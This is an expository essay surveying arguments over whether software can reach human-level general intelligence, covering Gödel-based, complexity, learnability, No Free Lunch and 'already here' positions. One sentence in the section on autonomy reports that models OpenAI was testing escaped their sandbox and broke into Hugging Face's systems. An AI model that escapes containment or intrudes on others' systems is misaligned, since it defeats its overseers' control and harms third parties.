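In *The Singularity*, Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a computational system. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that they are physical, so engineers might one day build a device that uses them. That would support the prediction that there will be human-level AI, but not the idea that *software* can reproduce human problem-solving, because the device would be doing something that no program can.

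If the fourth step held, it would rule out every program on every computer, however fast, but only because of one peculiar kind of sentence. A program that could never prove its own Gödel sentence might still repair lamps, learn chess and prove theorems as well as any person. Alan Turing said in a 1947 lecture that the theorems limit a machine that never makes mistakes, but do not limit how intelligent a machine could be if allowed to make some.

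### Are minds too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, base their case on the mathematics of complex systems. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), they compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university, reconstructs and criticises their argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). In outline, the argument is as follows.

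1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software.
3. An emulation needs a mathematical model that can predict the system's behaviour.
4. No mathematical model can do this for a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith describe complex systems as non-ergodic and non-Markovian. In a non-ergodic system, averages over time or over many cases lose information that matters. In a non-Markovian system, what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. For example, a person's reply to a harmless remark may depend on a quarrel they had ten years earlier, which an average over many people would miss. Landgrebe and Smith think no predictive model can fit data from such a system, and that even an approximate model will fail because its results diverge from reality exponentially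 fast.

Many systems do drift in this way, including some very simple programs. A one-line program can take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by one minus itself, multiply the result by four, and repeat. After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.300 becomes 0.043, while 0.301 becomes 0.620. Somebody who knew the starting value to only two decimal places could not predict the tenth result. A system can therefore be unpredictable and still be a program. The brain is far more complex than this example, and nobody knows its rule. But not knowing the rule is a separate problem from unpredictability, and research may solve it.

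A program also does not need to predict what one particular person will do. A weather model cannot forecast whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year, but it can generate a believable year of weather, with storms in the right seasons. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, suggests that trained models handle complex systems similarly, by using probabilities. Language models compute probabilities for every token. A Transformer can also draw directly on anything earlier in its text, though not on events the text never mentions, so the dependence on distant events is not a decisive obstacle either.

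Rapaport mainly objects that Landgrebe and Smith claim a mathematical impossibility without proving one. They say they mean the kind of impossibility that Turing proved for the halting problem. But their evidence is that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", which leaves room for unknown types. They answer that the advance needed would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg had ruled it out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and observes that prehistoric hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. He adds that a textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite describes such systems as algorithmic.

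He also denies that AGI needs a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but no human driver is. They complain that a machine may answer a cry for help with a routine question, or miss a pun, but people do both. Human abilities vary widely, and an AI system would only have to fall somewhere within that range. It would not have to work like a brain, just as two programs can sort the same list using different steps.

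Rapaport also argues that an imperfect model may be better than a perfect one. A hot-air balloon pilot needs to know how heating the air affects the balloon, and a description of every atom in it would only distract the pilot. People also act on partial models of the world, because they could never take everything into account in time. Ernst and Newell's description of the monkey and the bananas was useful partly because it left so much out.

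This does not show how good a partial model has to be. Rapaport admits that the gap between model and world will never close completely, and that nobody knows how small it must become before a system can cope with ordinary life. Some tasks tolerate much less error than others. These difficulties make AGI hard in practice, and Landgrebe and Smith's evidence supports no stronger conclusion.

One of their narrower and more easily tested claims was that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. By July 2023, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably did respond that way. He denied that it understood what it was writing, and expected AGI to need explicit reasoning and common sense as well as statistical learning.

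### A proof about learning from data

A third group of critics grants that the mind is a kind of computation and that a program could therefore match it in principle, but argues that nobody can find that program by machine learning. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a proof of this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, using an imaginary engineer called Dr. Ingenia.

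Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which describes how people behave in different situations. Each example pairs a situation, *s*, with something a person might do in it, *b*. A situation is a string of up to *n* binary digits, so *n* measures how complex situations can be. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that would be human-like in situation *s*. She must find an algorithm A, with a program no longer than some limit K, such that

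probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction on the right is the chance that a random choice of behaviour would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat it. The margin can be tiny, provided it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If two of 256 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 0.78 per cent of the time. If *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*², A has to succeed only 0.79 per cent of the time. Dr. Ingenia does not have to find such an algorithm on every attempt, as long as her chance of finding one is not negligible.

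Van Rooij and colleagues make their imagined engineer's task easier in other ways. Her data contain no errors or bias, she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and a suitable algorithm is certain to exist. They reason that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, real engineers must fail too, because their task is harder.

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies samples that each pair a string of digits, *x*, with a single digit, *y*, and promises that either a short, fast program predicts *y* from *x* perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly. The rest of the proof is by contradiction.

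1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method that always meets her target.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and give her method the samples as if *x* were a situation and *y* a behaviour.
3. Test the resulting algorithm on fresh samples, repeat this several times, and keep the best result.
4. If the best algorithm clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
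5. This would be a fast and reliable way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. No such way exists, so neither does the learning method.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the computational resources needed to learn human-like behaviour become astronomical as situations approach real-world complexity, and that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend this argument to single capacities such as language and reasoning. They also reject modelling the mind piece by piece, since a tractable way to make and join the pieces would be a tractable way to make the whole. ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible* reproduces a press release in which van Rooij calls AGI "impossible". This claim is stronger than the theorem, which concerns only the resources needed to find a suitable program and is compatible with such a program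 existing.

### Whose behaviour is the data?

Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in the second step. D begins as a description of human behaviour, but the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any distribution, including ones unrelated to people. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail on those samples, and then it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction. The proof therefore rules out a fast method that works for *every* such distribution, which computer scientists already knew not to expect, but does not show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

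Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks that computers can learn. The mathematics contains nothing specific to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection, and conclude that no computer can feasibly learn to label them, although neural networks already have. One could even conclude that no computer can feasibly learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

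Human behaviour has much structure that a learner can use. For instance, a record of people's chess moves contains almost no illegal ones. The proof does require that a fast program be able to generate the samples from D, a restriction that Guerzhoy reports van Rooij considers important. *Samplability Makes Learning Easier*, by Blanc, Koch and colleagues, shows that such restrictions can matter. It constructs a learning problem that needs exponentially many examples if the learner must cope with every distribution, but far fewer if it must cope only with those that a program can feasibly sample. But Guerzhoy points out that this restriction still admits countless distributions that look nothing like human behaviour, including strings of gibberish that no person would produce.

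A defender of the proof could answer that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour does include the hard cases. For example, someone could encrypt messages by hand with a secret key. A learner that saw only the messages and the encrypted results could not work out how to encrypt the next one, but neither could another person. If the examples included the key and the intermediate steps, the task might become easy. Guerzhoy thinks anyone who wants to repair the proof this way must show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour is interesting in its own right.

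They would also have to allow for the learner's inductive biases, or built-in assumptions, such as the one that convolution gives a vision network. The No Free Lunch theorem implies that no bias suits every problem, but one that suits human behaviour might make that behaviour learnable even if a blind search would take impractically long. Guerzhoy does not claim to know of such a bias, or that anyone will find one. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

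Language models provide some evidence, because writing is a kind of human behaviour. A model with a loss of 3.9, which is modest by current standards, gives a typical probability of about 2 per cent to the token that the writer actually used. A random choice among 50,000 tokens would be right 0.002 per cent of the time, so the model does about a thousand times better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that their theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex, and that good results on ordinary text do not show how a model would do on more unusual material. They predict that rigorous tests will reveal large differences from human behaviour, and they cite studies that found some. But such differences could also come from poor data or an unsuitable learning method, which better engineering might correct.

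## The view that human intelligence is not general

Unlike most people who argue about whether a program could match human general problem-solving, Yann LeCun thinks that people have no such ability. In his view, they are good at the problems evolution fitted them for and mistake these for all possible problems. If he is right, there is no general human ability for software to reproduce, and AI researchers should be trying to build something else.

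### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun has held this view for years. In 2022 DeepMind released Gato, a single network that could do about 600 tasks, including playing games, labelling images and operating a robot. According to O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?*, LeCun responded that there was no such thing as general intelligence, though human-level AI was a useful goal. In a later talk in Paris, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called human intelligence "quite specialized" and AGI "kind of a misnomer". His team at Meta preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence", which became the name of his company.

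The dispute became public in December 2025, and The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides. LeCun said on a podcast that people think of themselves as general, "but it's simply an illusion". His example was chess, which he thinks people play badly because they lack the memory to search a large tree of possible moves.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could have invented chess, science and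 the Boeing 747. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with Hassabis.

The invention of chess shows that people can set themselves problems that played no part in their evolution. It is weaker evidence that they can solve any problem, because people designed chess for other people, and a game that nobody could follow would not have caught on.

### Chess, evolution and limited resources

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) made the case at greater length two months later. It considers two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an educated adult can already do many things, such as plan, walk, recognise objects and think abstractly. The second is that a person can specialise in almost any field, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues object that both reasons are circular, because anyone who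 measures generality by the tasks that people do will find that people are general.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. Because it is no longer hard to write a program that plays much better than he does, they conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Walking, by contrast, seems easy to people but is hard for robots, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. They attribute this pattern to evolution, since walking mattered for survival and chess did not.

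The chess argument shows that people are far from the best possible players, but not that they can do only a narrow range of tasks. Someone who plays weak chess, cooks, mends bicycles and can contest a parking fine has a much wider range than Deep Blue did, without being outstanding at any of these things. The O'Reilly article, written by someone who admits to being fair at chess and poor at Go, asks whether human intelligence requires expertise at all. Chess would count against human generality if people could not learn it, but most people can learn the rules in an afternoon.

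The argument from limited resources is more general. If a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero, so a specialist with the same energy will do better at its own task. Goldfeder and colleagues point to AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and greatly outperformed earlier methods by concentrating on that problem. They expect that a system that had to fold both proteins and laundry would fold proteins less well. They think this is consistent with Sutton's bitter lesson, because researchers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still benefit from training on proteins alone.

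The argument for specialisation works when tasks compete for the same resources, but not all tasks do. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can improve performance if the tasks share a structure, and harm it if they require conflicting changes to the model's parameters. A language model that learns multiplication can use it in physics, accounting and cooking. A broad system can also overtake a narrow one. AlphaProof, which only proved theorems, solved three of six Olympiad problems. A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of six, working from the problems' ordinary wording. A specialist trained with the same resources might have done better still.

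Goldfeder and colleagues also count a large network as specialised when it sends each input to the parts that suit the task. By that standard, a hospital that can treat most illnesses is specialised because it employs heart surgeons and eye surgeons. The human mind may likewise consist of specialised parts and still handle a wide range of problems.

### What universal intelligence means

The term that Hassabis accused LeCun of misapplying has an exact definition. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that would apply equally to people, animals and machines. They started from definitions by psychologists, most of which described an individual succeeding at something in surroundings it did not fully know. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, accordingly take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals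 in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. The terms have the following meanings.

- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything the agent has observed, received and done so far, and chooses its next action.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It is computable if some program could generate its responses.
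- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for most.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of its rewards.

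Legg and Hutter illustrate environments with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins the coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best guess is one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, a guess of two is right 81 per cent of the time and a guess of one only 18 per cent.

Suppose the shortest program for the fair game has 10 bits and the shortest for the biased game has 12. The table compares a player who always guesses one with a player who watches the coins and adjusts.

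| Environment | Weight | Reward for always guessing one | Reward for learning from the coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins | 1/1,024 | 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Biased coins | 1/4,096 | 0.18 | nearly 0.81 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.00053 | nearly 0.00069 |

The second player scores higher because neither player knows at the start which game it is in. A slow learner would lose more rounds before it noticed the bias, so quick learners usually score higher on the measure. Goldfeder and colleagues are only partly right to object that Legg and Hutter emphasise ability over adaptability. Legg and Hutter see intelligence as the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows. They argue that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, and that solving it after trying a vast number of answers may need little intelligence.

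No one can calculate an agent's score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can find the shortest program for every environment. The program lengths also depend on the universal machine that runs the programs. A machine with chess built in, for example, would need only a short program for chess. Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that a suitable choice of machine can make almost any agent look clever or stupid.

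Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the definition. Without a principle of this kind, there is no reason to favour these weights over others.

Hassabis is right that the ideal of doing well in every computable environment is different from what most people mean by general intelligence. A person who falls short of that ideal may still learn to do well in a great many environments. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they had not confused the two kinds of generality, because they think people have neither kind.

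### No Free Lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that true generality is not feasible because of the No Free Lunch theorem. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, another for optimisation in 1997. In the learning version, a learner sees the labels of some items and has to guess the labels of the others. If every possible labelling of the whole set is equally likely, all learning rules have the same average accuracy on the unseen items.

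An example with three mushrooms is enough to check this. Each mushroom is either edible or not, which gives eight possible labellings. The learner finds out whether two of the mushrooms are edible and guesses whether the third is.

| First | Second | Third | Guess the same as the second | Guess the opposite of the second | Always guess yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong | right |
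| yes | yes | no | wrong | right | wrong |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong | right |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right | wrong |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong | wrong |

Each of the sixteen possible rules is right for exactly four of the eight labellings, because a rule always makes the same guess after the same two labels, and every pair of labels is followed by yes in one labelling and no in another.

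But the result depends on all eight labellings being equally likely. Mushrooms in one basket often belong to one species, so suppose all three labels agree in three baskets out of four. "Yes, yes, yes" and "no, no, no" then each have a probability of three eighths, and the other six labellings share the remaining quarter equally. Guessing the same label as the second mushroom's is now right 83 per cent of the time, guessing the opposite is right 17 per cent, and always guessing yes is still right half the time. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this basket because the labellings are not equally likely.

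Real problems tend to have simpler patterns than problems drawn at random from all possible ones. Among all the ways of labelling a thousand items yes or no, fewer than one in a thousand can be described in a way that is more than ten bits shorter than a plain list of the labels. An average over all labellings is therefore mostly an average over noise, which nobody has reason to predict. A learner that favours simple patterns will do badly on labellings that systematically break them, but such labellings rarely occur in practice. Legg and Hutter's weights reflect a similar assumption, which is why agents can differ in universal intelligence even though the no-free-lunch theorem makes all learners equal when every labelling counts equally.

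A bias toward simplicity can also help with many kinds of task at once. In one experiment in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), GPT-2, an early language model, generated simpler sequences, on average, than a uniformly random choice would, even before training, when its parameters were random. So a network can have this bias before it has learned anything about a particular subject.

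The theorem applies equally to people and machines, so it cannot show that either is more general. It also applies to the goal that Goldfeder and colleagues prefer, since no system learns new tasks faster than another when averaged over all possible tasks. They avoid this problem by limiting their goal to tasks that people can do and other useful tasks. But defining AGI by the tasks that people can do limits it in the same way. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that such a definition should not use the word "general", which is an objection to its name.

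*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls the No Free Lunch theorems uninteresting because a system only needs to do well in nearly all environments, not every one. It then asks whether generalising might be very hard for some other reason, since institutions, and people working with computers, still have blind spots. That is possible, but the No Free Lunch theorems are not evidence for it.

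### Why being a Turing machine is not enough

Hassabis's appeal to mathematics has a similar weakness. With pencil and paper, a person can in principle carry out any program, including Deep Blue's. But a person examining one position a second would need more than 1,100 years to get through as many positions as Deep Blue examined in three minutes. Hassabis's claim is therefore true of a person with unlimited time and paper, but LeCun was talking about a person sitting at a chessboard.

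Many devices are universal without being intelligent. In 2009, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published a universal Turing machine with only 15 states and two symbols, so its rule table has at most 30 entries. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) used this machine to test whether language models are universal too.

They first converted the machine into an equivalent set of 1,857 rules for rewriting a string of symbols. Each rule looks at two symbols near the front of the string and adds one or two symbols to the end. A system that applies every rule correctly can run any program, as long as the string can keep growing. A version of Meta's Llama 4 applied all 1,857 rules without a mistake when given instructions found by an automated search.

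Lewandowski and colleagues then tested untrained networks. They kept each network's random parameters fixed and trained a separate encoder and decoder to translate symbols into the network's inputs and its outputs back into symbols. Above a certain size, these networks also applied every rule correctly. The encoder translated each symbol separately, so the untrained network itself had to respond to the combination of two symbols.

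An untrained network is universal, but it cannot hold a conversation or find a way round a closed road, so being universal is not enough for general intelligence. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a language model easier to program without widening what it can compute in principle. They add that when a trained model fails at a task that a computer can do, there must be a prompt that would make it succeed. But finding that prompt may be as hard as finding the program that GPS's successors were looking for.

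Hassabis also claimed that a general system can *learn* anything computable, which is a stronger claim than that it can run any program. A learner has to find the program from experience, and countless programs may fit what it has seen. It could try them all in order of length, but that is the same hopeless blind search described earlier. The qualifier "given enough time" therefore leaves out most of what makes one learner more intelligent than another.

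Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. This is true of every physical system. For a function that takes 60 yes-or-no facts and gives a yes-or-no answer, a complete list of answers would take about 10^18 bits, or more than 140,000 terabytes, and most such functions have no description much shorter than the list. But some can be described in one line, such as "answer yes if most of the facts are yes." People may therefore be able to learn most of the functions that have a pattern worth finding, even though they can store almost none of the possible functions.

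### A substitute for AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI). An SAI could learn to surpass people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They argue that a definition should describe something feasible, be consistent, and give researchers a way to assess progress, and that existing definitions of AGI do not meet these criteria.

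| Existing definition | Their main objection |
|---|---|
| Hassabis: can do pretty much any cognitive task that people can | People are not general, so neither is a system that matches them |
| OpenAI: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |
| Legg and Hutter: achieves goals in a wide range of environments | No finite system can be strong in every computable environment |
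| Chollet: acquires skills efficiently, allowing for its priors and experience | Close to SAI, but he calls the limited human range "general" |

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence can compare two systems even if neither could ever reach the maximum score. The objection to it wrongly treats that maximum as a goal the systems must reach.

SAI may be at least as ambitious a goal as AGI. It covers every task that people can do, which is at least as wide as Hassabis's definition, and it requires better than human performance. A single system that met it would have general intelligence in the ordinary sense. If the goal is instead a collection of systems that each learn one task, SAI is closer to a policy of building narrow systems well. Goldfeder and colleagues' account supports both readings. They define SAI as something that can adapt to any human task, but they also write that the AI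 that folds proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry".

Speed of learning is a sensible measure, but the result depends on whether it is measured in time or experience. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three days of training, whereas someone who plays ten games a day for thirty years plays about 110,000. The program learned in far less time but needed about 45 times as many games, though it also became stronger than any person. The result also depends on what a learner already knows, since a language model trained on thousands of chess books starts with some knowledge of chess. Chollet's definition accounts for prior knowledge, but the one-line measure for SAI does not. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave it to other researchers to define which tasks are useful.

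Eric Siegel, a machine-learning consultant who used to teach at Columbia University, replied to their paper in the *Machine Learning Times* article "AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". He understands superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) as a welcome return to narrow AI that tackles one task at a time. He agrees that human skills are a peculiar collection shaped by evolution, and thinks "adaptable" is the best word in the name because people can measure adaptability. But he suspects that "superhuman" and "intelligence" will sustain the hype that the paper criticises, and that the term is a catchy enough buzzword to attract investors to companies such as LeCun's.

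The paper also supports LeCun's research programme. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, the paper favours world models, partly on the ground that errors compound, and argues that the dominance of GPT-style models slows progress. Someone could accept all its claims about human specialisation and still expect language models to learn new tasks quickly.

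### The word and the fact

Much of this dispute is about what "general" means. People have general intelligence in some senses of the term and lack it in others.

| Sense of "general" | Do people have it? |
|---|---|
| Better than chance on a flat average over all possible labellings | No, and no learner could |
| Acts well in every computable environment | No, and no finite system could |
| Can run any program, given unlimited time and memory | Yes, with pencil and paper, but so can an untrained network |
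| Can learn a wide range of problems, including unfamiliar kinds | This is the factual dispute |

LeCun and Hassabis disagree less about machines than about the meaning of "general". *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, an online discussion, quotes LeCun's view that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. One participant points out that most people would call that AGI. Another argues that people are general because they can learn "anything not everything", meaning that a person can learn any one subject but doesn't have time to learn them all. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, and LeCun also denied that language models would lead to human-level intelligence. By May, LeCun was describing real intelligence in a way that is close to what other people mean by general intelligence.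 The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports him saying that real intelligence appears when someone solves new problems without prior training.

Goldfeder and colleagues offer little evidence about how far people can learn outside the tasks they evolved for. Their main examples are chess and echolocation (finding objects by their echoes, as bats do), and they say people cannot echolocate at a high level. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues, and in 2021 researchers at Durham University reported that ten weeks of training had improved both blind and sighted volunteers' ability to judge objects and navigate by echoes. As with chess, people can learn echolocation but only to a limited level, which is far below that of bats.

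There is evidence that human problem-solving depends on a problem's form. In one number game, two players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Most people find this game awkward, but it is equivalent to tic-tac-toe if the numbers are arranged in a three-by-three square whose rows, columns and diagonals all add up to 15.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
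| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

In one game, two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are laid out in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, the game becomes noughts and crosses, which a child can play. Both versions would be equally hard for a program that searches through the possible moves. Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon measured a similar effect in 1985 with disguised versions of the three-disc Tower of Hanoi. Some versions took people 16 times as long, on average, as others with the same structure.

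This supports LeCun, because a fully general solver would not need sixteen times as long when the discs are replaced with something else. However, the people in the experiments could solve the disguised puzzles, and a player who discovers the square can make an awkward game easy. GPS could not change its representation in this way. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* suggests that general intelligence is not a single thing, and expects AI systems to combine superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few people would make. If so, people and machines may each be general in different, uneven ways, and each may solve problems that the other cannot.

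Most children who go to school learn to read, even though writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have prepared people specifically for it. A defender of LeCun's view can say that reading uses older abilities to see shapes and understand speech. But if every task that people manage to learn counts as one they were prepared for, no result could show that they had learned something outside that range. A fair test would specify in advance which abilities people start with, then measure how well they learn a task that those abilities do not fit.

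## The view that it has already been done

Some researchers think that software already has the general ability that LeCun denies to people. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, published the essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They based the claim on the many things that language models could do without being trained to do them. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. He treats generality separately from level of ability. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general, though barely articulate.

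This standard is low, because a system could meet it by attempting every task described in words, even if it failed at most of them. In February 2026, four researchers made the stronger claim that current models match people in depth as well as breadth.

### Judging machines as people judge one another

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* as a comment in the journal *Nature*. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist and Leon Bergen is a linguist. In outline, they argue as follows.

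1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can, across many fields and with more than superficial skill.
2. People have general intelligence, and they recognise it in one another from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head.
3. It is only fair to judge machines in the same way.
4. Current language models perform well enough, over a wide enough range, to meet this standard.
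5. So the best explanation of their performance is that they have general intelligence too.

Johnson, who summarised the argument for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. In a 2025 Turing test, judges who exchanged text messages with a person and a machine took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The expert level includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest level is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think models have reached the lower two levels, and that demanding the highest would be unfair because few people reach it.

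They state that they assume people are generally intelligent. They call the opposite view, which LeCun holds, coherent but too remote from most discussion of AI to consider. Their comparison would still hold if LeCun were right, since models could share whatever broad but limited ability people have.

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects that their definition cannot separate intelligence from a good imitation of it, just as defining gold as a yellow metal would include pyrite. This objection matters a great deal for whether a machine understands anything, but less for whether it can solve problems, because a proof written by an imitator can still be correct.

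### What critics say the models lack

Language models need far more text than people do. A thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps a hundred million words, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard plays just as well as one who reached it in a year. The two are equal at chess, but if both took up Go, most people would bet on the faster learner. General intelligence includes the ability to learn to solve unfamiliar kinds of problem, so their answer applies only to what a model can already do.

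A better answer would be that a trained model can learn a new rule from a few examples in its instructions, with no change to its parameters. The relevant measure would then be how much experience the model needs to learn something new, rather than how much its initial training required.

Chen and colleagues concede that language models act only when given a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked, and say that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but not for intelligence. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, in the discussion *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), replies that in an unfamiliar situation nobody has specified the task, so a general problem-solver must be able to work out what is worth doing.

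This objection conflates choosing a problem with choosing the steps to solve it. A plumber does not choose which house has a leak, but must decide to turn off the water. GPS set such subgoals, and reasoning models set them more flexibly. They can also take steps that nobody wanted. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The answer therefore succeeds for problems that someone else poses, but it will not satisfy Deutsch, who considers choosing the problem a large part of general intelligence.

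Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence doesn't need a body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. But Hawking could move normally until his early twenties, so his case shows that a person can keep their intelligence without moving, but not whether a learner could acquire it that way. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, suggests that a body matters because it lets a learner act and get feedback from its surroundings.

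Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law, gives an example of what a system can miss if it learns only from text. Law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Leiter explains that policy or politics sometimes sways judges, but their written opinions mention only the legal reasons, so the other reasons are missing from the text models learn from. Another commenter answers that this is ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems right, though a law student can learn what is missing by working in a court for a year. Lacking a body may leave gaps in what a system can learn, but it does not rule out general intelligence.

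The last of these objections is that language models have no world model. Chen and colleagues reply that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By that standard, a system that can say what happens to a vase when someone pulls away the tablecloth has at least part of a world model. The standard is too easy to meet, because a system could give the right answers without using an internal model to produce them.

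### The look-up table

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objects to the whole argument in a comment on Daily Nous, saying that good answers alone do not establish intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block published a well-known version of this objection in 1981. Block imagined a table that lists every possible typed conversation up to some length, with a sensible next reply to each. A machine that only looked up replies in the table would pass any test conducted through a keyboard. Nobody would call the machine intelligent, although the people who filled in the table would have to be intelligent.

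Maudlin argues that we still have grounds for thinking that other people are intelligent, because we know more about them than their answers. We understand intelligence first from our own case, and we know that other people have similar brains. If someone without a phone answers well, it is reasonable to infer that they are doing something like what we do. He compares this to judging at a glance that the fruit in a shop grew on a tree. A glance is usually enough, but not if you know that somebody has been making convincing fakes. Likewise, engineers built language models to produce human-like text, so such text is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person.

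We can ask a model for more evidence of general intelligence than we ask of a person without being prejudiced, even if, as some claim, models have already provided much more. A little evidence is enough for a person because people are alike. Almost anyone who can explain a joke can also count the chairs in a room. We can't assume that a model's abilities go together in the same way.

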